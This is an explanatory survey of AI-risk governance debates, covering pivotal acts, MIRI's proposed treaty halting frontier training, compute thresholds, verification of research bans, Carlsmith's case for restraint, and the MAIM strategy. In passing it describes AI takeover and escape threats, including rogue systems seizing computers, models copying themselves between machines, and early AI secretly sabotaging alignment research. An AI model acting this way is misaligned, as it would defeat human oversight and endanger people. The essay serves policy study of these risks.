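### Christiano on many small contributions

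*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a week after *AGI Ruin*, accepts many of the claims in *AGI Ruin* but calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. Christiano describes three other ways aligned AI could reduce the risk. It could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned systems, and use up "free energy", by which he means the opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already repaired most weak software, a rogue system will have fewer computers to take over.

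Together, these contributions have to keep lowering the yearly hazard even as more actors gain the capability, though no single contribution has to be decisive.

A commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* supports the gradual view with a comparison to nuclear power. Heroic firefighters might save a failing reactor, but engineers make reactors safe mostly by adding many layers of protection. The commenter also challenges readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years. A reply argues that because AGI is new, the rarity of such acts in the past is weak evidence, and that general advice against heroics doesn't help people recognize the exceptions. Both comments are reasonable, but neither settles the question, which depends on how AI develops.

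Whether small contributions are enough may depend mainly on the order in which AI's abilities arrive. They work if AI becomes very useful for safety before it can take over, and if the gap is long enough for people to use that help. Christiano expects this, because he thinks AI will improve gradually and will greatly speed up alignment research by the time it can double the pace of AI research. There may be no time for small improvements to add up if abilities jump suddenly, or if the dangerous ones come first, which could happen even if progress is gradual.

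Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether humans could check an AI's plan for a pivotal act before it acts. Yudkowsky thinks they could not. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding it. That seems right for software or a mathematical proof, but it is less reassuring for a design for microscopic machines. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that humans might take months or years to understand such a design. They would have to be sure that the machines would attack GPUs and leave people alone.

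By 2026 there was some evidence about which picture was more accurate, and lc judges that it favoured Christiano, who had expected AI systems to learn from many small tasks and then contribute to large projects alongside humans. Companies were already using AI heavily in their research, but the sudden jump in AI progress that Yudkowsky warned of had not yet happened.

This record supports Christiano's forecast more than his conclusion. One of lc's commenters points out that companies train models mainly for work that is profitable and easy to check, such as programming, and that models were much worse at the conceptual research that alignment may need. Another replies that the published results of automated safety research were already stronger than those of automated capabilities research. A commenter in the thread denies that such results are central to aligning superintelligence, and someone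 replies that this is far from obvious. A model that helps with both safety and capabilities research may not give safety any lead.

### Who would have the right to do it

Most of Yudkowsky's examples require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. Christiano points out that a laboratory with that much power could dictate a new world order, even if it intended only to restrict powerful computers, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

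Alignment does not remove this danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might dominate humanity, while an aligned one would give whoever controlled it the power to do the same. An act that left one group as the only owner of an aligned AGI would therefore replace the risk from many careless developers with the risk from a single unaccountable one.

A more basic objection concerns consent. A ban on building AGI restricts what people may do, and in a democracy a majority would normally have to agree to it before anyone enforced it. A small group that imposes the ban with overwhelming technology skips that step, even if its reasons are good and nobody gets hurt.

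A commenter under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* goes further and calls the notion of a pivotal act "borderline insanity". He imagines a laboratory telling the public that its AGI will do something drastic to stop dangerous rivals, but that nobody knows what. Another commenter replies that this is backwards, because developers would choose a minimal pivotal act in order to have a concrete plan and avoid trusting an imperfectly aligned AI to decide what is best for the world. That is a fair correction, but it answers only the complaint about uncertainty. People might still reject the plan if they knew exactly what it was.

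Yudkowsky's longtime colleague Nate Soares accepts that it would be wrong for a small group to decide humanity's future. He would prefer a competent worldwide effort but doesn't expect one. Without one, he thinks whoever has the first AGI should end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He compares a group that fixed its own values forever to ancient Romans imposing theirs on everyone who came after them.

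He expects the people who succeed to behave well, partly because alignment researchers already take this problem seriously and partly because solving alignment requires unusual competence and good sense. This is the weakest part of his answer, because executives or officials may control the first AGI rather than the researchers he knows, and technical competence doesn't guarantee restraint. His plan also relies on nobody rushing once the outside danger has passed, and internal time pressure is a reason to doubt that.

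### From pivotal acts to a treaty

In August 2023, Barten wrote that the pivotal act had "gone thoroughly out of fashion". He saw no sign that leading laboratories, governments or policy institutes were planning one, and said they talked about regulation and non-proliferation instead. Some supporters may have stayed silent, which would make the decline look larger than it was. A commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary were afraid to discuss it, and argued that they should debate the options openly.

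But the later record of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, largely supports Barten. MIRI had long worked on the technical problem of alignment. In December 2020, by MIRI's later account, Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Around that time, MIRI began to scale back its alignment research and turned towards public communication and governance (MIRI, 2024). In November 2023, its chief executive submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk. *Written statement* describes MIRI's focus as the technical challenges of smarter-than-human AI (Bourgon, 2023).

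MIRI made the new strategy explicit in January 2024, when it said that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction. It also noted that the release of ChatGPT had made many groups more willing to discuss the risk. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed relatively more hope in agreements between governments to halt frontier AI for a very long time. The next month, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

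MIRI has kept to this position. Its June update, *Announcing* (2026), reports an op-ed in The Hill that urged the US government to lead a global halt. A memo on MIRI's list of recent posts, updated in October 2026, collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures as evidence that China is willing to engage on AI governance. Soares and Yudkowsky have also endorsed a recent post on that list on MIRI's behalf.

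The change follows from Yudkowsky's own argument. A pivotal act needs an aligned AGI, so if nobody can align one in time, the first AGI cannot safely perform the act. A treaty aims at the same result without an AGI. It is also close to what Critch called a pivotal process, since many states would carry it out. However, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty allows limited military action as a last resort, which answers Yudkowsky's old question about force.

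The treaty is harder to reconcile with the claim in *AGI Ruin* that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. lc thinks that claim was probably wrong, and cites Soares and Yudkowsky's recent book as evidence that they now agree. lc argues that building leading models takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, so governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter replies that Yudkowsky had accepted that a delay was possible but denied that it would last, because somebody in a small country would eventually have enough chips. lc's argument is strongest for new frontier models. If a fixed level of capability is already dangerous and keeps getting cheaper, reaching it will take fewer people every year.

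*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by MIRI's governance researchers, recommends preparing for a long halt because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is and a short delay might not be enough. Governments would have to keep enforcing the halt until somebody found a lasting solution, and nobody knows when that will be.

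## A standing global limit on AI training and research

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI drafted their proposed halt as a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They borrowed much of it from arms-control treaties and describe its numbers as best guesses. The United States and China would lead, as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose rule changes.

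The drafters want nearly every country to join because a smaller halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What the treaty would forbid

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
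| Between 10^22 FLOP and these limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban starts below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act is much more permissive. It places requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't forbid such training (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

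People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making those models much more capable. The technical body could exempt work it considers safe, such as training systems for self-driving cars or medicine.

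Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and factories would have to stop making chips that nobody could track. Inspectors would also check that the chips in data centres were running old models rather than training new ones. One way to ensure this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires them to exchange far more data than running a model does.

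The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore break the ban, but only slowly. Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. The drafters think a data centre with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, 100 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months.

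One such run would probably not produce a dangerous model, since the drafters set the threshold below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods. But that margin shrinks as methods improve.

### Why the threshold has to keep falling

The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, which is at the low end of the estimates. A fixed threshold would then let developers train more capable models every year. To keep covering the same capability, governments would have to cut both the threshold and the maximum size of unmonitored clusters to a third each year. They could not raise these limits again without losing that coverage, because developers would still know the more efficient methods.

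If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the ban would have to extend down to 10^22 FLOP within ln(100)/ln(r) years. The treaty currently requires no approval at that level. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within ln(16)/ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ban must start at 10^22 FLOP after | Unmonitored limit must fall to one H100 after |
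|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 1.12× (a tenth of the 3× rate on a logarithmic scale) | 42 years | 25 years |

Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to train a dangerous model. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

The treaty's voting rules could also keep the limits from tightening. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a permanent cut. The same rule would prevent either of them from loosening the limits alone, but if methods keep improving, an unchanged threshold would allow increasingly capable AI.

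The alternative is to stop the methods from improving. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. It would also ban funding, teaching or publishing this research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

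The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here partly because progress can come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about 7-fold, as much as two ordinary years of progress. Inspectors could prepare for a steady decline in compute requirements, but a jump like that might make the threshold useless before inspectors knew about it.

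### Whether limits on chips would slow research anyway

The research ban would matter less if limits on chips were enough to hold researchers back. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how many operations the original experiments for each innovation took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was, then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

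About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still require many chips. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the amount at which MIRI's treaty would begin to require approval.

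The treaty would also leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the size of Barnett's stricter hardware cap. Its chip limits by themselves would therefore have allowed at least half of these innovations.

The study could be wrong in either direction. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and innovations that companies kept secret. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The compute required has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical such innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap would hold back more of the new research than it would have in the past.

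The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains to a few changes that help more at large scale. They suggest that the apparently steady progress in algorithms may owe more to compute budgets, which grew about 4-fold a year, than to a regular supply of new ideas. If so, freezing the budgets would slow progress even if researchers remained just as inventive.

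A cap could also prevent people from recognising a good idea. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Under a strict cap, researchers might have ignored it, though they would probably still have adopted layer normalisation, which helped models of every size.

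*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the disagreement into two simple models. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

so better algorithms can raise capability without limit even if T never changes. In the opposite extreme, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them:

capability = T × min(A, T)

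Once A is greater than T, raising A further leaves capability at T². A cap on compute would then still limit capability even if automated researchers invented far better algorithms.

The evidence so far leans towards the second model, but it comes from a period when companies were rapidly increasing compute. The paper points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that need little compute, a possibility Barnett also raises.

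Slower progress would still be very useful, as the last row of the table shows, but it would not stop the ratchet. Fogelson and colleagues' framework predicts that small developers will catch up in the long run even if leading companies keep many of their innovations secret, unless progress shared across the field falls to zero.

### How governments could check on researchers

Verifying a research ban is harder than verifying a limit on training because an illegal project may need only a few experts and a small cluster. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. He lists 28 measures that might help, though five, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

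He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help the most in exposing secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also interview researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so a state that recruited many of the best for a secret laboratory might attract attention.

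Scher prefers automated checks for known companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Inspectors could also examine the code for every training run in a monitored data centre and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory that discovered a better algorithm might then be unable to use it on a large cluster without revealing it. This is one of the stronger ideas in the paper, since it could limit the damage from undetected research. It fails if the new algorithm is efficient enough to train a dangerous model on hidden chips.

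Most of the effect might come from making the research illegal. Companies would lose their investors, and most scientists would not want to risk prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a 10% effort would turn the 3-fold yearly fall into the 1.12-fold fall in the last row of the table. But progress may slow less than effort does, because the remaining researchers would include those with secret government support, and a small group that pursues the best ideas can accomplish more than its share.

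States have cheated on this kind of treaty before. Carlsmith mentions the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years despite an international convention against such weapons. That convention had no effective way to check compliance. MIRI's treaty would have one, but with a serious gap. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Both countries could still use spies and satellites, but these are least reliable for detecting research that needs only a few rooms and a modest amount of electricity.

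#### If AI does the research

Everything above assumes that research needs scarce human experts. If AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem even without automation, which would make them harder to deal with. Interviews and whistleblowers would become less useful because fewer people would know about the work. Monitoring research would become easier in one respect, because people object less to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a scientist.

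Governments could try to keep such models from existing. As an example, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring finished models to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But nobody can yet determine the full extent of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe. If capable models already existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them, which would work only if the inspectors had found nearly every relevant chip.

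In August 2025, MIRI's drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgment is probably the most outdated part of their plan. By late 2026, leading companies were using AI heavily in their own research, so a treaty signed now might have to control the use of some models from the first day.

### Losing the option to stop

Some governments would rather wait to stop AI development until they are surer of the danger. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether they would still be able to stop it by then. He uses the MIRI treaty as his model of what stopping would involve and describes fifteen ways stopping could become much harder or impossible.

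| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Owners defeating the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from letting models reason for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive on its own | None | None |
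| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; lack of enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, but they follow a sensible pattern. A new government can accept inspections that the last one refused, and a determined one can collect scattered chips until there are too many. But nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm or be certain of recovering every copy of a model.

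The pathways also make each other worse. If smugglers have hidden thousands of chips, for example, an advance in distributed training becomes more dangerous because it can be used on more unmonitored hardware. If countries then need stricter inspections to trust each other, they are more likely to refuse them.

#### Why stop training rather than police use

Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains what he calls a catastrophically dangerous model. The term includes models that could cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. He assumes that no existing system meets this definition.

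A trained model needs so few chips to run that inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones once such a model existed. They would have to recognise forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or ensure that each chip ran only approved models. Barnett thinks preventing the use of a model could be practically impossible if its weights were public.

Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because its developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Training a large model involves copying its weights onto many chips and saving many intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof records accounted for all of these, someone could have recovered the weights by measuring the chips' physical behaviour while they ran. The developer might do this, and more easily than an outsider could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Rival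 governments would therefore have to watch the developer indefinitely, and even then they could not rule out that someone had moved a copy elsewhere before they started.

A model that could find its own computers and copy itself between them would be even worse. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding against the pulses.

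#### No clear point of no return

Barnett recommends that governments act early because, he argues, nobody can tell when it will be too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model could start a runaway process of AI research.

This argument applies equally well at any date. It could have justified a halt in 2020, and it gives a government no way to tell acting early from acting far too early. It is more persuasive as a case for preparations, which make up most of what Barnett recommends. Governments could register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and make companies disclose dangerous capabilities. These steps would cost relatively little if the danger turned out to be small, and without them a later halt might be impossible.

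### The case for buying time

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, returned to these questions in a 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that safety research takes time, and that humanity could lose control of AI if developers do not have enough time for this research before each new generation. Some opponents of restraint accept that this could realistically happen. Carlsmith says their position amounts to planning to die in those cases, and that people should try to do better.

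He supports building the ability to slow down even if nobody needs it yet. He disputes the view that an international effort is hopeless, because political will could change sharply as AI transforms the world. The Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money, which shows how much countries can do when they feel threatened. However, they were fighting a visible enemy, not giving up a profitable technology because of a forecast.

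#### Why rivals might cooperate

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, your country has a strong reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

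Whether holding back is worth it depends on how much you value leading the world. If a future that your country leads is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, racing alone has an expected value of 0.5. If both sides hold back, the expected value is 0.9 times the value of a future in which neither dominates. Holding back is better if you value that shared future at more than about 0.56.

Both sides could then settle into either restraint or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. A government that keeps saying its rival will cheat may make cheating more likely. But the argument applies only to leaders who believe in the danger. A leader who considers extinction very unlikely will race anyway, and a global halt has to deal with every such leader who has enough chips.

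#### Years or decades

Carlsmith thinks restraint is much more likely to last a few years than several decades, mainly because of algorithmic progress. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year instead, these times would be about 1.3 and 2.6 years.

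A pause would probably slow progress, as Carlsmith expects, but automated research could speed it up. He guesses that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world. He doubts that they could restrict algorithms for decades, particularly in each other's territory. The surveillance needed for high confidence would itself be frightening.

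A few years might still help a lot, because researchers could use them to solve the easiest remaining safety problems, and even partial progress lowers the risk.

#### The price of waiting

Even during a perfectly enforced pause, people would go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Carlsmith puts the average yearly risk of death at about 0.75% per person, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the background risk it adds.

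Suppose that the risk from building superintelligence starts at 20% and halves with every five years of research, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the background risk completely. For someone concerned only with people alive today, the best delay would be about 10 years, which would leave a risk from AI of about 5%. For someone concerned with the survival of civilisation, it would be about 24 years, which would leave a risk of about 0.7%.

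Nobody knows how fast safety research would reduce the risk. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Nick Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and generally favoured a delay of at most a few years. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps many more, would probably be justified. He also criticises campaigners who support a pause even if the risk is 1% or less, without asking how quickly more time would reduce that risk.

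### The case against a global halt

The most common objection is that a halt will never work, and the AI treaty's own precedents give this some support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and many people credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and did the same. The AI treaty's drafters consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard a record as good as the nuclear treaty's would be a failure.

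The proposed treaty would block the sale of AI chips to countries outside it. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still face sabotage or military attack if it resumed dangerous work. These threats make cheating less attractive, but they could also lead to war, perhaps over a false suspicion.

#### Who would hold the power

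Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a product without making it, as aviation authorities do with aircraft, while companies keep competing. Rival countries have no neutral regulator that they all trust. Their governments might therefore merge their AI development into a single project, or rely on one military power to enforce the rules. Either could create the kind of permanent enforcer that critics of world government fear.

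MIRI's drafters accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they consider the present course worse. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, they write, between one and ten people might control it. This is a strong argument against leaving AI companies alone, but a weaker one against strict national regulation without a global halt, which would limit the companies without creating a worldwide system of enforcement. The drafters would answer that national rules do nothing about the countries that lack them.

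Restraint could also help authoritarian governments. If democracies are ahead and agree to stop, their rivals have time to catch up and may learn the democracies' secrets through the inspections. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this, either because they consider extinction so much worse than dictatorship or because they assume nobody could control a superintelligence.

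#### What happens if the halt fails

A halt that ends suddenly could leave people less prepared than if they had never tried one. Chips and ideas might build up during the halt, and when the limits failed, society could face several years of progress at once, having had little chance to adapt to intermediate systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that restrictions on AI depend on a single barrier also applies to the MIRI treaty. The treaty has several barriers, but a good enough algorithm would get around the limits on both training runs and clusters, leaving only the ban on using that algorithm. The drafters reply that society cannot rely on defences instead, because at least one new technology will almost certainly be too dangerous and too hard to defend against. If both criticisms are right, governments would need to enforce a halt and also strengthen their defences while it lasts.

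### Deciding when to lift the limits

The drafters want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Development would then resume in a project the whole world could monitor.

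The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. The treaty has no expiry date, and its council can amend it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place even if everyone else wanted them gone. A review conference would meet every three years, but it could not end the treaty. These rules protect the halt from impatient governments, but they also give people who fear permanent enforcement good reason to object.

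The evidence would also be hard to get. Researchers could test their methods only on models the treaty allowed, which would be much weaker than a superintelligence. A method that worked on all of them could still fail on the first system able to deceive its testers. Demanding near-certainty might therefore mean never lifting the limits, while the background risks continued.

Carlsmith wants restraint to work through standards that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than through one long pause that ends when somebody announces a solution. Developers would have a way to earn permission for the next step. The standards might have to change if unapproved projects were catching up, since holding back the careful developers would then achieve less.

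To get international permission for its next system, an American company might have to show that the system is safe by revealing its most valuable methods to a body that includes Chinese officials, or people secretly working for China. If China had a hidden project, it could use those methods immediately. Chinese companies would have the same worry about American officials. A total ban would avoid this problem but would leave no way to approve a safe system. Carlsmith hopes that AI tools could one day evaluate a system without revealing its secrets, but he does not know of a reliable way to arrange this.

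How long the halt must last also depends on who does the safety research. Carlsmith favours automated alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow. MIRI's drafters think that might work if done far more cautiously than companies operate today, but is too uncertain to rely on, since early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might secretly sabotage the research. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the halt to make people more intelligent so they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements before the enhanced people could do the research.

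A halt that waits for human enhancement may therefore last longer than governments can enforce limits on algorithms. Automated research might finish sooner, but it needs AI systems that are good at AI research, and someone could steal a copy of one and use it to do the forbidden research in a hidden data centre.

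## Covering every developer through a few countries and suppliers

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but a lasting safety rule has to cover every developer, including companies not yet founded. If the rule required every developer's consent, any one of them could block it. Governments can avoid this problem by controlling something developers need. For now the best candidate is advanced chips, because large AI projects need thousands of them and very few countries can supply them.

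### How a supplier can bind people who never agreed

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Taiwan a "critical chokepoint" because the world has no other source of high-end AI chips. Whoever controls a chokepoint can attach conditions to every sale without the consent of the buyer's government, since the buyer's only alternative is to go without.

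American export law already works this way. It applies when a chip passes from one foreign owner to another, and to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A data centre in a country that has signed no agreement may therefore need a licence from the US government.

International law has a loose equivalent. In 2004 the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to require all countries, including those that hadn't joined the relevant treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But the Council had to leave enforcement to each country, whereas a chip supplier can enforce a requirement itself by refusing to ship.

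Chip suppliers have power over developers only as long as a dangerous system needs a lot of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium and point to a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores. This is good evidence that a group with few chips will have weaker models than a group with many at the same date. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, so the group with few chips could eventually build a dangerous model too.

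Controlling chips after they have been sold is another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest software that would locate a chip by timing signals from several known places, and switch it off if it is in a country where it isn't allowed. Chips could also need regular permission to keep running, so that they could be disabled much as an owner can disable a stolen iPhone. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these features to be perfectly secure, and see them as a supplement to inspections and export licences.

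### The Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. Their strategy has three parts, each dealing with different actors.

#### Sabotage between major powers

If one country races to build superintelligence, it might keep control of the system and dominate its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before either happens. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

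A rival could first spy on the developer, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with malware or, as a last resort, missiles. Burying the data centre would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

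MAIM requires no treaty, only a shared understanding that a bid for dominance will fail. Like a pivotal act, it stops other people's projects by force, but states would use abilities they already have, so nobody has to align an AGI first. It could go badly wrong if a government mistook an ordinary commercial data centre for a bid for dominance, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and agreed rules about escalation.

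The threat works best against huge projects, because a small group gives a foreign government much less to find or attack. Some groups would not care about the threat anyway.

#### Keeping AI from everyone else

To stop terrorists and small hostile states, the strategy relies on denying them high-end chips and dangerous AI models. Governments would license every sale of a high-end chip, require owners to report resales, and send inspectors to check the chips' locations against the records. AI companies would guard their model weights and screen customers seeking access to dangerous abilities.

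Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to make model weights safe from the best intelligence services. Doing so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. They accept that China may steal some models. Their plan can still work after a theft as long as China also keeps the stolen weights from everyone else.

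Control through a few countries and suppliers stops working once a model's weights are published. Hendrycks and colleagues write that when the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction become public, they are "irreversibly proliferated". They propose an international ban on publishing models with the abilities of an expert virologist. They also say that non-proliferation is not a permanent defence against misuse, but is meant to give governments time to make society more resilient.

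#### Competitiveness

The third part is about a country's own strength. Hendrycks and colleagues want Western countries to build chip factories at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off their chip supply. They report that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 10% or more.

This is sensible advice for a country worried about its supply, but it works against the second part of the strategy. If several countries make advanced chips, they all have to enforce the same limits, and any of them can undercut the rest. China is already trying to become independent in chipmaking. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it spends about as much on its chip industry each year as the United States committed in its entire CHIPS Act.

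| Part of the strategy | Whom it restrains | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Major powers with very large projects | Small or hidden projects, and people who do not fear retaliation |
| Non-proliferation | Terrorists and small hostile states | Anyone who has enough chips already or can download the weights |
| Competitiveness | Nobody directly | Everyone, and it adds suppliers who must cooperate |

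An ordinary careless company does not fit any of these rows well. It has bought its chips legally, is not seeking world dominance and would pass a background check. Hendrycks and colleagues favour government testing and legal liability for such companies over requiring a licence to develop AI. But tests and liability come from national law, so a company could move to a country that has neither. The strategy therefore still needs universal consent to cover careless companies, though not to cover the largest and the most hostile developers.

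### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States tightened its chip controls on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the change is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on physical shipments.

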